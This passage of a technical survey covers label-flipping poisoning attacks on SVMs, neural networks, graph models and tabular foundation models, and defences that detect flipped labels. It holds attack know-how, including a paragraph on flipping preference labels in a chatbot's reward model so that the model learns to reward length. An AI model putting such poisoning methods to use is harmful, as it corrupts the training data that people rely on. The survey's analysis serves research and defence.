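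The computation required rises quickly with the budget because N has to rise too. Each iteration adds at most one flip to one set, so using the whole budget takes at least L − 1 iterations, and more if the search switches between sets. If N grows in proportion to L, the number of retrainings grows roughly as L². With 500 training examples and 100 flips, even the minimal choice of N = 100 with M = 10 requires about 11,000 retrainings, each slower than with 200 examples.

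### Results on artificial data

Xiao and colleagues first compared the attacks on two artificial datasets with two features each, one separable by a straight line and the other by a parabola. They trained on 200 points, flipped 20 of the labels and tested on 800 other points, with C = 1 and γ = 0.5. The table gives the test error. The entry for random flips is the most damaging of ten random sets, so it shows somewhat more damage than a typical set of independent flips would.

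| Attack | Straight line, linear kernel | Straight line, RBF kernel | Parabola, linear kernel | Parabola, RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 2.3% | 2.3% | 25.5% | 2.5% |
| Random, best of ten | 5.5% | 5.5% | 25.8% | 5.9% |
| Nearest first | 4.1% | 6.3% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| Farthest first | 4.9% | 2.4% | 26.8% | 2.9% |
| ALFA | 4.9% | 10.4% | 27.5% | 14.6% |
| ALFA-CR | 8.0% | 14.5% | 26.9% | 13.1% |
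| ALFA-tilt | 5.1% | 16.4% | 25.0% | 8.6% |
| Correlated clusters | 10.0% | 11.9% | 27.5% | 21.8% |

Correlated clusters did best where the kernel matched the shape of the data. With the RBF kernel on the parabola data, its flips raised test errors from 20 to 174, while the most damaging of ten random sets raised them to 47. The search chose flips by counting errors on the training points, but the damage extended to separate test points.

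With the RBF kernel on the straight-line data, ALFA-tilt and ALFA-CR did more damage than the cluster search. One possible reason is that ALFA-tilt tries complete sets of 20 flips, so it doesn't have to start from small sets that have almost no measurable effect. Xiao and colleagues do not test this explanation.

With the linear kernel on the straight-line data, ALFA and ALFA-tilt did slightly less damage than the best of ten random sets of flips. This small difference means little, because with 800 test points an error rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. Each column also comes from a single training set, so the attacks might rank differently on another sample. On the parabola, the linear SVM was already wrong about a quarter of the time, so no attack could make much difference.

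### Results on real data

The second comparison used five real datasets (dna, acoustic, ijcnn1, seismic and splice) with 23 to 124 features. Xiao and colleagues took 500 training examples from each, tuned C and γ by cross-validation, and flipped up to 20% of the labels. They measured the error on 500 separate examples and averaged it over five repetitions.

In the paper's overall results, correlated clusters and the three ALFA searches brought the error close to 50% at a flip rate of 20%, while the random, nearest-first and farthest-first strategies barely reached 30%. Results varied between datasets. With the RBF kernel, correlated clusters came close to 50% error on dna and seismic. On acoustic and ijcnn1, ALFA and ALFA-tilt did about as well as correlated clusters with much less computation, so an attacker would often have gained little from using correlated clusters.

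Farthest-first flips worked fairly well against linear SVMs but poorly against those with an RBF kernel. Xiao and colleagues conclude that flips far from the boundary may not generally affect nonlinear SVMs. In the 2012 experiments with ALFA, however, farthest-first flips raised the error of an RBF classifier on straight-line data by about 23 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 in 2015. The earlier experiment also flipped 20 labels, but in a training set half the size, so the effect of distant flips seems to depend strongly on the experimental set-up.

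### Why bounded kernels did not protect the SVM

In the 2015 experiments on straight-line data, all four searches did more damage with the RBF kernel than with the linear one. Earlier work in robust statistics had recommended bounded kernels, whose values cannot exceed a fixed limit, after showing that with them a small change to the training data has only a limited effect on SVM-like classifiers. The RBF kernel is bounded because it never exceeds 1, while the linear kernel xᵢ·x grows without limit as a point moves away from the origin.

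Xiao and colleagues explain that a bounded kernel protects against an attacker who can move training points arbitrarily far away. This protection does not help against label flipping, because the attacker cannot move points. The RBF kernel also lets the boundary bend, which gives the attacker more ways to change it.

The bound C also limits each point's weight separately, so with an RBF kernel, 20 points flipped to the same label can together shift a test example's score by up to 20C.

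This does not contradict the theory, which concerns small changes, because the attacker changed 10% of the labels. The farthest-first results fit the theory. On the straight-line data, these flips raised the linear SVM's error from 2.3% to 4.9% but hardly affected the RBF classifier, in which a distant point has little influence elsewhere. The comparison between kernels is also imperfect because C = 1 does not constrain both kinds of boundary equally.

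### Coordination or better choice of points

The 2015 results show that a careful search can find much more damaging flips than simple rules do, but not how much of the damage comes from coordination. A search may choose labels that each do more harm when flipped alone, labels that do more harm when flipped together, or both. Xiao and colleagues did not separate these two effects for SVMs, as the 200-point example did.

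The obvious missing baseline is to flip each label alone, retrain, and then flip the 20 labels that did the most damage individually. This takes only 200 retrainings for the artificial data. Nearest-first and farthest-first are poor substitutes because they rank points by distance from the boundary rather than by measured damage. Another useful test would be to replace each flip in the final set with one that does equal damage alone, then measure how much of the joint damage remains.

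The correlated clusters attack also had two advantages unrelated to coordination. It chose sets by their error rate, the measure that Xiao and colleagues used to compare the attacks, while the other attacks used substitutes for it. It also retrained the classifier far more often. With the same amount of computation, ALFA-tilt could have tried thousands of random hyperplanes and kept the set with the highest error.

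Xiao and colleagues list as limitations their assumptions that the attacker has perfect knowledge and that every flip counts equally toward the attacker's limit. They leave attacks with partial knowledge to future work. They also kept C and γ fixed as they increased the number of flips. A victim who tuned these settings on the corrupted labels might get a different, possibly more resistant classifier.

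Later work has reused parts of the comparison. For instance, *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes ALFA, ALFA-tilt and the three simple strategies as attacks on SVMs. This reuse helps defenders compare their methods, but it doesn't separate the two sources of damage.

### Searching for patterns instead of individual labels

A beam search can also look for a rule for choosing which labels to change. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAVAGE, which searches for rules that introduce label errors, missing values or missing rows. A rule might flip the positive labels of people in a certain age range with a certain type of job. The search starts with rules that use one attribute, tunes the ranges and flip probability of each, and retrains the whole pipeline to measure the damage. It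 keeps the most damaging rules and extends them one attribute at a time.

The resulting flips are concentrated and tend to go in one direction. They also resemble errors that could arise without an attacker, the kind of error Zhu and colleagues want to test. On the Adult census data, label errors in 15% of the rows reduced the AUC below 0.6 for every data-cleaning method they tried. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

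Zhu and colleagues also compared their beam search with a random choice of 100 rules, using the same tuning for both. Across eight data-cleaning methods on the Adult dataset, the AUC was between 0.61 and 0.81 with the best random rule and between 0.32 and 0.67 with the beam search. This comparison isolates the benefit of the search better than the 2015 one does. But several of the methods fill in missing values, so the experiment probably tested missing values rather than flipped labels. The budget was also very large, at 50% of the rows.

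In a separate comparison at a budget of 10%, the worst of 100 random corruptions left a logistic regression model with an AUC of 0.85, while SAVAGE reduced the AUC to 0.58. More random trials therefore seem unlikely to produce errors as damaging as those found by search.

### Exact search on small problems

A greedy search does not show how close its result is to the worst case. Integer programming, which treats each label as either flipped or not, can show this, at least for small problems. A solver divides the possible sets of flips into groups and discards a group once it can prove that no set in it beats the best one found so far.

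The hard part is including the victim's training in the program. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) does this for SVMs with any kernel but without the constant b. The method replaces the training step with the conditions a trained SVM must satisfy, then rewrites every product of variables as a set of linear constraints. This takes one extra variable for every ordered pair of training examples, or 40,000 for 200 examples, so the computation needed for the exact method grows quickly.

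*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) writes out each step of gradient-based training as part of a mixed-integer program, with the starting point and order of examples fixed. The method was tested on a linear SVM trained on 100 artificial points, each with nine features computed from the original two. Within one hour, the solver could prove that it had found the most damaging set of flips only for budgets of up to five flips. For larger budgets, it still gave a valid upper bound on the damage.

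To find strong attacks faster, Sosnin and colleagues added a local search. It takes the solver's best set of flips, swaps a few flipped labels for unflipped ones, and retrains on many such variants in parallel. If no variant does more damage, it tries larger swaps. This lets it improve on some sets where the correlated clusters method would stop, because that method changes only one label at a time. For budgets of up to about four flips, the local search can try every possible set. With 100 training points, there are roughly 4.1 million sets of up to four flips.

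Annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a local optimum, suits the same kind of problem. *Filtering out mislabeled training instances using black-box optimization and quantum annealing* (2025) uses it for defense, to choose which of the 2ⁿ subsets of n training examples to keep.

Sosnin and colleagues did not run correlated clusters on their 100-point problem. Doing so would show how far the greedy search falls short of the true worst case for up to five flips. The comparison would be less informative for budgets of 20 or 100 flips, where the search has many more chances to end up with a poor set.

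## Searching against other classifiers and with partial knowledge

The searches in the 2015 comparison attack an SVM trained on a few hundred examples, and the attacker knows everything about it. Other attacks target logistic regression, neural networks, graphs, or a model the attacker cannot see. Most replace the victim's training with something simpler, so the reported damage depends on how well the replacement matches the real victim.

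### Greedy flipping on a validation set

Paudice and colleagues give the attacker a separate validation set with correct labels. The search then works as follows:

1. For each label that is still correct, flip it, retrain the classifier and record the average loss on the validation set.
2. Keep the flip that gave the highest loss and undo the rest.
3. Repeat with that flip in place until the budget runs out.

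It would take less computation to carry out the first step once and flip the L labels with the highest losses. This method picks the same first flip as the greedy search but can differ on every later one, because only the greedy search tests each candidate with the earlier flips in place and so favours flips that reinforce them.

Like correlated clusters, the greedy search adds one flip at a time. But it keeps a single set of flips, tests every remaining label instead of a sample, and never undoes a flip, so it cannot correct a poor first choice.

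The greedy search needs nL − L(L − 1)/2 retrainings to flip L of n labels. For 20 flips among 100 training examples, it needs 1,810, while ranking the labels once needs 100. Paudice and colleagues used samples of this size, and flipping 20% of the labels multiplied a linear classifier's error by between 2.8 and 6.0. Attacking all 13,007 handwritten digits in one of their datasets at the same flip rate would take about 30 million retrainings. They did not compare the greedy search with a single ranking, so their results don't show how much the extra retraining helps.

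### Attacking through a surrogate

*Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models* (Zhao, An and colleagues, 2017) presents a faster method that can also work without knowing the victim's learning algorithm. The attacker chooses target weights w* and tries to turn the victim's weights toward them by maximizing the cosine of the angle between the two. To lower overall accuracy, the attacker gets w* by training a classifier on the data with every label reversed. For a targeted attack, the attacker trains it on the chosen examples with the desired labels.

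Each training label has a soft variable between 0 and 1, which starts at a random value. At every step, the method moves these variables in the direction that increases the cosine and reduces them if their total exceeds the budget. It then flips the labels with the largest values and retrains. For an RBF kernel, which has no finite list of weights, it approximates the kernel with random sine and cosine features.

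The weights of a linear classifier are the sum of αᵢyᵢxᵢ over the training examples. To compute the gradient, the method treats each αᵢ as fixed when a label changes, whereas ALFA-CR calculates how the αᵢ of the margin points respond. This approximation makes each step fast and works for logistic regression as well as SVMs, but it leaves out how the victim's classifier adjusts until the next retraining. In an SVM, it also gives reserve points a gradient of zero, so the outcome depends partly on the random start. Zhao and colleagues report the best of 50 runs.

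The attack reduced an SVM's accuracy on W8a, a dataset of 10,000 examples, from 90% to 30% by flipping 30% of the labels. It did more damage than ALFA or the best of 50 random sets of flips.

To test transfer, Zhao and colleagues computed label flips using five surrogate models, then trained eight kinds of victim classifier on each set of flipped labels. The table shows the victims' accuracy averaged over three datasets, again with 30% of the labels flipped. The linear victims are an SVM, logistic regression and a least-squares SVM. Naive Bayes is a probabilistic classifier that treats the features as independent.

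| Surrogate | Linear victims | Polynomial SVM | RBF SVM | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 50% | 61% | 54% | 43% |
| Logistic regression | 53% | 61% | 65% | 41% |
| Least-squares SVM | 48% | 59% | 59% | 38% |
| Polynomial SVM | 70% | 60% | 68% | 50% |
| RBF SVM | 83% | 81% | 49% | 61% |

Flips computed on linear surrogates transferred well, even to classifiers with curved boundaries. Flips computed on the RBF surrogate badly damaged another RBF SVM but did much less harm to linear classifiers. On one dataset, they left a linear SVM with an accuracy of 94%. This is probably because flips against an RBF model exploit small bends in its boundary, which a flat boundary cannot follow, while flips that turn a flat boundary form a broad pattern that a flexible classifier can also learn.

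These accuracies seem to have been measured on the training examples, using their original labels. The nearest-neighbour victim scored between 69% and 71% in 14 of its 15 tests. Zhao and colleagues used MATLAB's default settings, which consider only one neighbour, and each training example is its own nearest neighbour. The classifier would therefore repeat every wrong label and score 70%, whichever labels the attacker chose, so its results don't show how the attack affects accuracy on new data. For the other victims, 70% is a useful reference point. Linear victims that scored around 50% had misclassified many examples whose labels were still correct, while those that scored 83% had correctly classified many examples whose labels were flipped.

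### A faster search for tabular data

ALFA looks for labels that the tainted classifier fits well and the clean classifier fits badly. Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, apply this idea to neural networks and call the result Falfa. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the search becomes very simple. Let f(x) be the clean network's score for an example, meaning the logarithm of the odds it gives to class +1, and let f_z(x) be the tainted network's score. The cost of flipping label i is then

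yᵢ (f_z(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))

The cost is negative if the tainted network has moved the example toward the wrong class. Falfa flips the labels with the lowest costs, retrains, and repeats until the labels stop changing. At the start, the two networks are identical and every cost is zero, so Falfa begins with random flips. These flips shift the network slightly in some direction. The next round flips the labels of the examples that moved furthest, which tends to shift the network further in the same direction.

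Chang and colleagues choose the flips with a linear program, but sorting the costs gives the same answer. Their printed algorithm also reverses the signs of a multiplier, setting it to +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, which removes the limit on the number of flips. Their written explanation gives the correct signs.

The tests of Falfa used ten datasets with 455 to 1,600 training examples each and a network with two hidden layers. At a flip rate of 10%, test accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points with Falfa, 7.4 with ALFA and 1.0 with random flips. The losses varied widely between datasets. On Phoneme, accuracy fell by 11.6 points with Falfa and 6.8 with ALFA, but on Yeast it fell by 2.3 and 10.4. ALFA used an SVM with an RBF kernel and Falfa used a neural network, so the differences between their results could reflect how well each attack searches, how vulnerable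 each classifier is, or both.

Falfa needed about two rounds on average, and ALFA needed more than five. On the slowest dataset, Falfa took 22 seconds and ALFA took 406, but on another, Falfa took 5 seconds and ALFA took 7. Chang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to ALFA's linear program, which has twice as many variables as Falfa's. That part of the gap would disappear if both methods sorted their flip costs.

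As the number of random flips rose, accuracy fell on both the training labels and the test set. With flips chosen by the two attacks on a hard dataset such as Yeast, training accuracy rose while test accuracy got no better. Someone who looked only at the training results might conclude that the problem was easy.

### Flipping a majority in each cluster

An attacker can also choose flips without training any version of the victim. The attack in *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models* (Tavallali, Behzadan and colleagues, 2021) first divides the data into clusters, each with a centre and a label, so that a new example would get the label of the nearest centre. In each cluster it targets, the attack needs to change just over half of the labels, and it uses the class that is rarest there. It starts with the clusters that need the fewest flips and continues until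 the budget runs out.

Tavallali and colleagues prove that if the clusters stay fixed and both sides know them, the number of extra errors on the training examples cannot exceed twice the number of flips, the same factor as in the earlier single-point example. Flipping 51 labels in a cluster of 100 examples with the same label produces 100 errors, while flipping 6 in a cluster of 10 produces 10. Small clusters therefore give slightly less damage per flip, so an attacker who wanted only the highest overall error would do better to start with larger ones. But small clusters need fewer flips to take over completely, and they may correspond to minority groups.

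The running time grows in proportion to the number of training examples, because once the clusters exist the attack only has to count and sort them. Tavallali and colleagues tested it on two sets of handwritten digits, one of clothing images and one of satellite images. They trained eight kinds of classifier on each flipped dataset, including decision trees and an RBF SVM, and reported the lowest error among them. The cluster attack did at least as much damage as random flips or flips near the decision boundary, and usually more. The tests did not include neural networks or a comparison with a search such as ALFA.

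### Why neural networks need an approximation

Training an SVM on a given set of labels has essentially one best solution, so a given set of flips does a fixed amount of damage. A neural network's training loss has many low points, and the one that training reaches depends on the random starting weights, the order of the examples and when training stops. Two networks trained on the same labels can therefore disagree on some test examples, and this disagreement may be larger than the effect of a single flip. A search that retrains the network to compare flips can hold the random choices fixed, but it may then find flips that work only for those choices. Averaging over several runs avoids this but takes much more computation.

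Gradient searches have a related problem because they need to know how the trained weights change when the labels change. For a convex model, this can be worked out from the conditions for an optimum, as in ALFA-CR. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) explain in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that many earlier attacks either depend on convexity or become too slow for deep models. They also say that non-convex models appear to be robust to label flipping. But they class the label-flip attack among those that use only the training data and no knowledge of the model, so this apparent robustness is weak evidence about searches designed for a particular network.

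One approximation uses influence estimates around a trained network. With the logistic loss, the earlier formula for the shift in a logistic regression model's weights applies with two changes. The gradient of the network's score with respect to its weights replaces xᵢ, and a small constant added to the curvature in every direction makes H invertible. The formula describes a small move from one solution, but retraining from scratch may end at a different one.

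A second approach replaces the network with its linear approximation around a fixed set of weights. If the victim also minimizes squared loss with a penalty on large weights, each flip has a fixed effect on the output for a given test example, as it does in an SVM with a very small C. An attacker who wants to change one prediction can therefore rank the labels by this effect. The ranking is exact for the linear approximation, but the real network may respond differently.

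The attacker can also freeze every layer except the last. The frozen layers turn each example into a fixed list of features, so fitting the last layer is an ordinary logistic regression or SVM problem, and the searches for linear classifiers apply. This matches a victim who adapts a pretrained network by training only its last layer. If the victim trains all the layers, the features change in response to the flips, which can make the attack worse, as it did in the subpopulation experiments on photographs of faces.

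The same algebra applies to reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during its training. Each training example is a pair of answers to the same prompt, with a label recording which one a person preferred. The usual loss is log(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))), where r is the score, a the preferred answer and b the other. If training changes only the last layer, it is logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features, and flipping the label reverses the sign of that difference. Random flips mostly weaken the signal, but if an attacker flips only pairs in which the shorter answer won, all the flips push the model toward rewarding length, even if the prompts have nothing in common.

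### Flips that spread through a graph

A graph neural network classifies linked items, such as papers that cite one another. Each layer mixes the features of an item, or node, with those of its neighbours, so after two layers a node's representation includes information from up to two links away. Linked nodes therefore have similar representations, and a flipped training label that changes the prediction for one node tends to change it for its neighbours too. Labels are also scarce in these problems, so each one has more influence on the classifier. On Cora-ML, a citation network with 2,810 papers, researchers typically train on about 140 labels.

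Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, reduced Cora-ML to 93 nodes with 19 training labels and tried every possible single flip. The most damaging flip lowered test accuracy from 81% to 64%, averaged over ten data splits. They chose the flip using the same 55 test nodes on which they measured the drop, so the drop may be smaller on other nodes.

They also found six flaws in the way earlier studies had tested attacks on graphs. Some studies gave the victim 500 validation labels but only 140 training labels, although a real victim would use most of those labels for training. The studies also left out the variation between data splits, and attacked only models without defences. The other three flaws had measurable effects:

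- Equal numbers of training nodes from each class made the attacks look stronger. Random samples, which preserve the natural class sizes, reduced the damage from searched flips by up to 17 points.
- The victims used settings that other researchers had tuned on clean labels. Trying just 20 alternatives recovered much of the lost accuracy.
- The validation labels were always correct. This flaw made the attacks look weaker, because a real attacker could corrupt those labels as well.

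After all of these corrections, the strongest earlier attack did about 9 points less damage on Cora-ML, averaged over several models. At flip rates of 5% and 15%, the attack in *Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation*, published in 2022, did no more damage than random flips once the victim model's settings were tuned.

Lingam and colleagues then built a stronger attack from a simpler surrogate. They removed the nonlinear steps from the network and fitted it with squared loss, which makes its outputs linear in the training labels. The attacker tries to minimize the total score that the surrogate gives to the correct classes of the test nodes. If the attacker decides in advance which wrong label each node would receive, each flip changes this total by a fixed amount, regardless of the other flips, so taking the L most harmful flips is the best possible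 choice. Because the attack targets the total score rather than the number of errors, it can waste flips on nodes that the victim already misclassifies.

This attack was fast enough for a graph of about 169,000 papers. With 5% of the training labels flipped, accuracy fell to 48%, compared with 67% for random flips. On average, it also beat a more elaborate attack that runs 15 steps of the real network's training and calculates how the labels affect the result. Lingam and colleagues think this is partly because the elaborate attack is hard to optimize, whereas they can solve the simpler problem exactly.

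They also noticed that attacks often did more damage when restricted to flipping labels between two classes. An unrestricted attacker could choose the same flips, but the unrestricted search fits the surrogate too closely. At a flip rate of 15%, changing the victim's loss from the surrogate's squared loss to cross-entropy restored 6.0 points of accuracy after an unrestricted attack, but only 0.7 after a two-class attack. The unrestricted attack was stronger against a victim with untuned settings, but tuning them removed its advantage.

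### Labels supplied at prediction time

Tabular foundation models are pretrained networks that read a set of the user's labelled rows, called the context, together with a new row, and predict the new row's label without changing any weights. The prediction is a fixed function of the context labels, so an attacker can test a set of label flips by running the model once, without training a classifier.

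In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) flipped context labels for two tabular models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. The models had to tell malicious network traffic from benign, with 1,000 rows of each in the context. Every flip changed a malicious label to benign. Nassiri and colleagues describe no search and do not say how they picked the rows, so the flips were coordinated only in their direction.

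With 10% of the labels flipped on one of the two datasets, both models were still more than 99% accurate. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 was 98.9% accurate on one dataset and 99.6% on the other, while TabICL fell to 88.2% and 86.9%. If the 20% refers to the whole context, as in another of their experiments, the attack relabelled 400 of the 1,000 malicious rows. By the earlier calculation, randomly flipping 40% of the labels in one of two equal classes would give an 11-nearest-neighbour classifier an overall error of about 12%, close to TabICL's.

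TabPFN-2.5's small loss does not show that it can withstand carefully chosen flips, because the study did not search for any. Both tasks were also very easy, with clean accuracies above 99%. The study also does not show whether these models are more vulnerable than conventional ones, because its conventional classifier, XGBoost, was trained on clean labels throughout.

### What the attacker has to know

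| Attack | Training data known to the attacker | Victim's learning algorithm | Data used to choose flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paudice and colleagues | All | Known | Separate validation set |
| Zhao and colleagues, transfer tests | All | Unknown | Training set |
| Chang and colleagues | All | Known | Training set |
| Tavallali and colleagues | All, plus extra data in most of the main tests | Unknown | Clusters in the attacker's data |
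| Lingam and colleagues, linear surrogate | All, plus the graph | Replaced by a surrogate | Test set |

Attackers seem to need less knowledge of the victim's learning algorithm than the early SVM attacks assumed. Label flips chosen with linear surrogates worked against many other classifiers, and on graphs, attacking through a crude surrogate did more damage than attacking the real network directly. However, the RBF results show that choosing the wrong surrogate can still waste most of the allowed flips.

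The attacker may not need correct labels for the test or validation data either. Lingam and colleagues repeated their attack with a model's predictions in place of the true test labels, and their linear surrogate did almost as much damage as with the true labels. The role of the validation set in the greedy search is less clear. Paudice and colleagues give the attacker a validation set in their definition of the attack, but say in their experiments that the attacker has no access to the validation data. They do not say which examples they used to score the flips.

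All of these attacks assume access to the training data. Even when the learning algorithm is hidden, the attacker can see the features and label of every training example and can flip any label. Tavallali and colleagues gave the attacker 80% of each dataset to find the clusters, while in most of their main experiments the victims trained on only 20%. They report that the attack still raised the error significantly when both sides had the same amount of data. These experiments do not measure how much damage a spammer with a few email accounts could do.

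## Finding and correcting flipped labels

A defender can use label sanitization to find suspicious labels and remove or correct them before training. The defender does not know the true labels, so every method compares a label with other evidence of what it should be, such as the labels of similar examples or the output of a trained model. Correlated flips can corrupt that evidence as well as the label being checked, while scattered flips leave it mostly intact.

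### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Paudice and colleagues proposed a simple defence against their own greedy attack. For each training example, the defender does the following:

1. Find the k nearest other training examples, measured by the straight-line distance between their features.
2. Find the commonest label among these neighbours and the share of them that carry it.
3. If the share is at least a threshold η, set between 0.5 and 1, give the example that label. Otherwise leave its label alone.

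The defender can repeat the procedure until no label changes. It works well on flipped labels deep inside a class, where nearly all the neighbours still have the right label. Where the classes overlap, it also changes some correct labels, but Paudice and colleagues expect these mistakes to affect both classes about equally and do little harm.

They tested the rule on tumour records, handwritten digits and spam. In each test, they trained a linear classifier on 100 examples at a time and averaged the results over ten random splits. They show the absolute errors only as curves, so the table gives errors relative to the clean classifier.

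| Dataset | Error with 20% of labels flipped | Error after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| BreastCancer | 2.8 times the clean error | Similar to the clean error |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 6.0 times | Very slightly above it |
| Spambase | 4.5 times | Similar to it |

A larger k worked better when the attacker had flipped many labels, and a smaller k worked slightly better with few flips or none. Raising η made the rule change fewer labels, which weakened the defence but reduced the already small harm it did on clean data.

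The main experiments used η = 0.5. With two classes, the most common label among a point's neighbours always has at least half the votes, so the rule replaced every point's label with that one. The linear classifier was therefore trained on the output of a nearest-neighbour classifier.

The defender also needed 100 verified labels to choose k, as many as the training set contained. The defender could have trained on the verified examples alone and expected roughly the clean error. The experiment shows that relabelling can undo the damage, but not that it is worth doing when the defender has as many verified labels as unverified ones. Relabelling would be more useful to a defender with 100 verified labels and 10,000 unverified ones.

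### When the neighbours are wrong too

Paudice and colleagues left attacks with coordinated flips for future work. A calculation with 1,000 training examples, 200 flipped labels and k = 11 shows why such attacks are a problem. If the flips are scattered, few examples have mostly wrong labels among their nearest neighbours, as in the earlier calculation, and relabelling leaves about 12 wrong labels.

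If all 200 flips are instead in a region of 300 examples that belong to one class, two thirds of the labels there are wrong, so the vote usually gives the wrong label. The rule restores about 24 of the flipped labels but changes about 88 of the 100 correct ones. The table also shows a stricter rule that needs 9 of the 11 votes. The table's figures do not account for examples near the edge of the region.

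| | Scattered flips | Concentrated flips |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels before relabelling | 200 | 200 |
| After relabelling by simple majority | 12 | 263 |
| After relabelling with 9 of 11 votes | 77 | 223 |

The stricter rule does less harm in the flipped region but misses more than a third of the scattered flips. If the attacker flips every label in a region of 200 examples, the neighbours' labels there all match, so neither version of the rule changes any of them.

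These figures are inferred from the voting rule, as there seems to be no published test of neighbour relabelling against concentrated flips. The closest evidence is from Drory and colleagues, who found that nearest-neighbour classifiers resist scattered flips but not concentrated ones. Relabelling by simple majority applies that classifier to the training set, so it should also fail where flips are concentrated.

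An attacker can also search directly for flips that defeat relabelling, where each training point is given the majority label of its neighbours. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) presents an approximation algorithm, with a proven guarantee, for choosing the flips that make the neighbours' vote wrong at as many training points as possible. Apart from details such as ties, the number of such points equals the number of wrong labels left after relabelling.

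Flips chosen to turn a linear boundary can have the same effect. In the 200-point example, the aligned attack relabels positive points with high values on the second axis as negative. The genuine negative points there keep their labels, so nearly every label in that region is negative and the flipped labels match those of their neighbours.

### Disagreement with a model's predictions

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) compares each label with the prediction of a model that did not train on that example. The defender gets these predictions by splitting the data into parts and predicting the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. Each class has a threshold, which is the average probability the model gives that class on examples labelled with it. An example is suspect if its label differs from the most probable class among those that reach their thresholds.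 Using a separate threshold for each class helps avoid changing too many labels to a class about which the model is overconfident.

The method assumes that labels flip independently, with a probability that depends only on the true class. When this is false, it can miss every flipped label. For the same 1,000 examples, 500 in each class, suppose the model's output at each point equals the mix of labels around it. If the 200 flips are scattered, the model gives every example's true class a probability of 0.8. The threshold for each class is 0.68, so the method flags all 200 flipped labels and no correct ones. If the flips are concentrated in the region of 300, the model gives the true class 0.33 and the wrong class 0.67 there. These probabilities are below the thresholds of 0.78 and 0.90 respectively, so the method flags nothing.

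*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) lists a similar failure, in which error in the model's predicted probabilities causes the true class's probability to fall below its threshold. With concentrated flips, the probability falls below the threshold even if the model has learned the local labels perfectly.

Ordinary labelling mistakes are not independent either. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed every label in this collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. They then ran confident learning on the 40,000 test documents with eleven models. Their review had found 11.8% of the test labels wrong or uncertain. Confident learning caught only 10.5% to 22.8% of these, depending on the model, and the most accurate model caught the fewest. Between 40% and 57% of its flags were correct.

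Many of the mistakes were memos labelled as letters. Across the whole collection, Larson and Leach moved 3,878 documents from "letter" to another category, and 3,253 of them were memos. The training labels contained the same mistake, so the models had probably learned it. This may be why the method found only 12% of the wrong labels among test documents labelled as letters, but Larson and Leach did not test this explanation.

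False alarms also reduce the benefit of automatic correction. The most accurate model flagged about 880 documents, and about 500 of them had wrong labels. Changing every flagged label automatically would fix at most 500 errors and create about 380. A person who checked the flagged documents would find wrong labels in more than half of them, compared with about one in eight documents picked at random, but would miss nearly 90% of all the wrong labels.

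### High training loss

Another common check ranks examples by their training loss, or by how slowly the loss falls. A network usually fits broad patterns before it memorizes exceptions, so an isolated wrong label tends to keep a high loss for longer. Correlated flips, such as those ALFA searches for, form a pattern that the network can also fit early, so this check can miss them.

In the 200-point example, a defender can flag every label that disagrees with the averaging classifier's prediction. After 40 random flips, this catches about 34 of the wrong labels and wrongly flags about 25 of the 160 correct ones. After 40 aligned flips, it catches only about 16 wrong labels, fewer than half as many, and still wrongly flags about 22 correct ones.

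TRIM, a defence that alternates between training a model and dropping the examples it fits worst, gave uneven results against attacks on subpopulations. Jagielski and colleagues tested it on face photographs, adding two mislabelled examples for every genuine member of the target group. TRIM removed all 48 points of damage for one group, but for another the damage was 24 points without TRIM and 26 with it.

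### Clustered poison and outlier filters

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes coordinated attacks that defeat filters for unusual training data. The attacker adds new examples with chosen features, up to 3% of the training set. The defender uses one of five filters to remove the most unusual 5% of each class. Two filters measure distance from the class averages. The other three use the training loss, the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, and how poorly an example fits the main directions of variation in the data.

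The attack still raised the error of a linear SVM from 3% to 24% on Enron spam and from 12% to 29% on IMDB reviews. It succeeded partly because it placed the added examples close together. This gave them near neighbours and made the model more likely to fit them, which lowered their loss. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang also prove that clustering need not weaken the attack. For a two-class SVM or logistic regression, if the filter's limits are fixed and convex, copies of two distinct points, one per class, can produce any classifier that the same number of scattered points could produce.

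Clustering the added examples did not get them past the filters based on class averages, because 3% of the data cannot move an average very far. To pass these filters, the attacker had to keep every added example within the allowed distance, which limited the damage. On the MNIST digits 1 and 7, one of the attacks barely changed the error.

An attacker who can only flip labels cannot place points this freely. But the neighbour-distance filter and the one based on directions of variation ignore labels, so flipping an example's label does not change its score. Outlier filters also work poorly against attacks that alter images but not labels, such as *Witches' Brew* (2020). In tests on that attack, a filter that removed 500 images caught 248 poisoned ones on average, while random removal would have caught 200.

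Some researchers have since tried to prove limits on the damage that any attack within a given budget can do. Others have tried to base the check on something the attacker's labels cannot affect.

### Checking labels in features that never saw them

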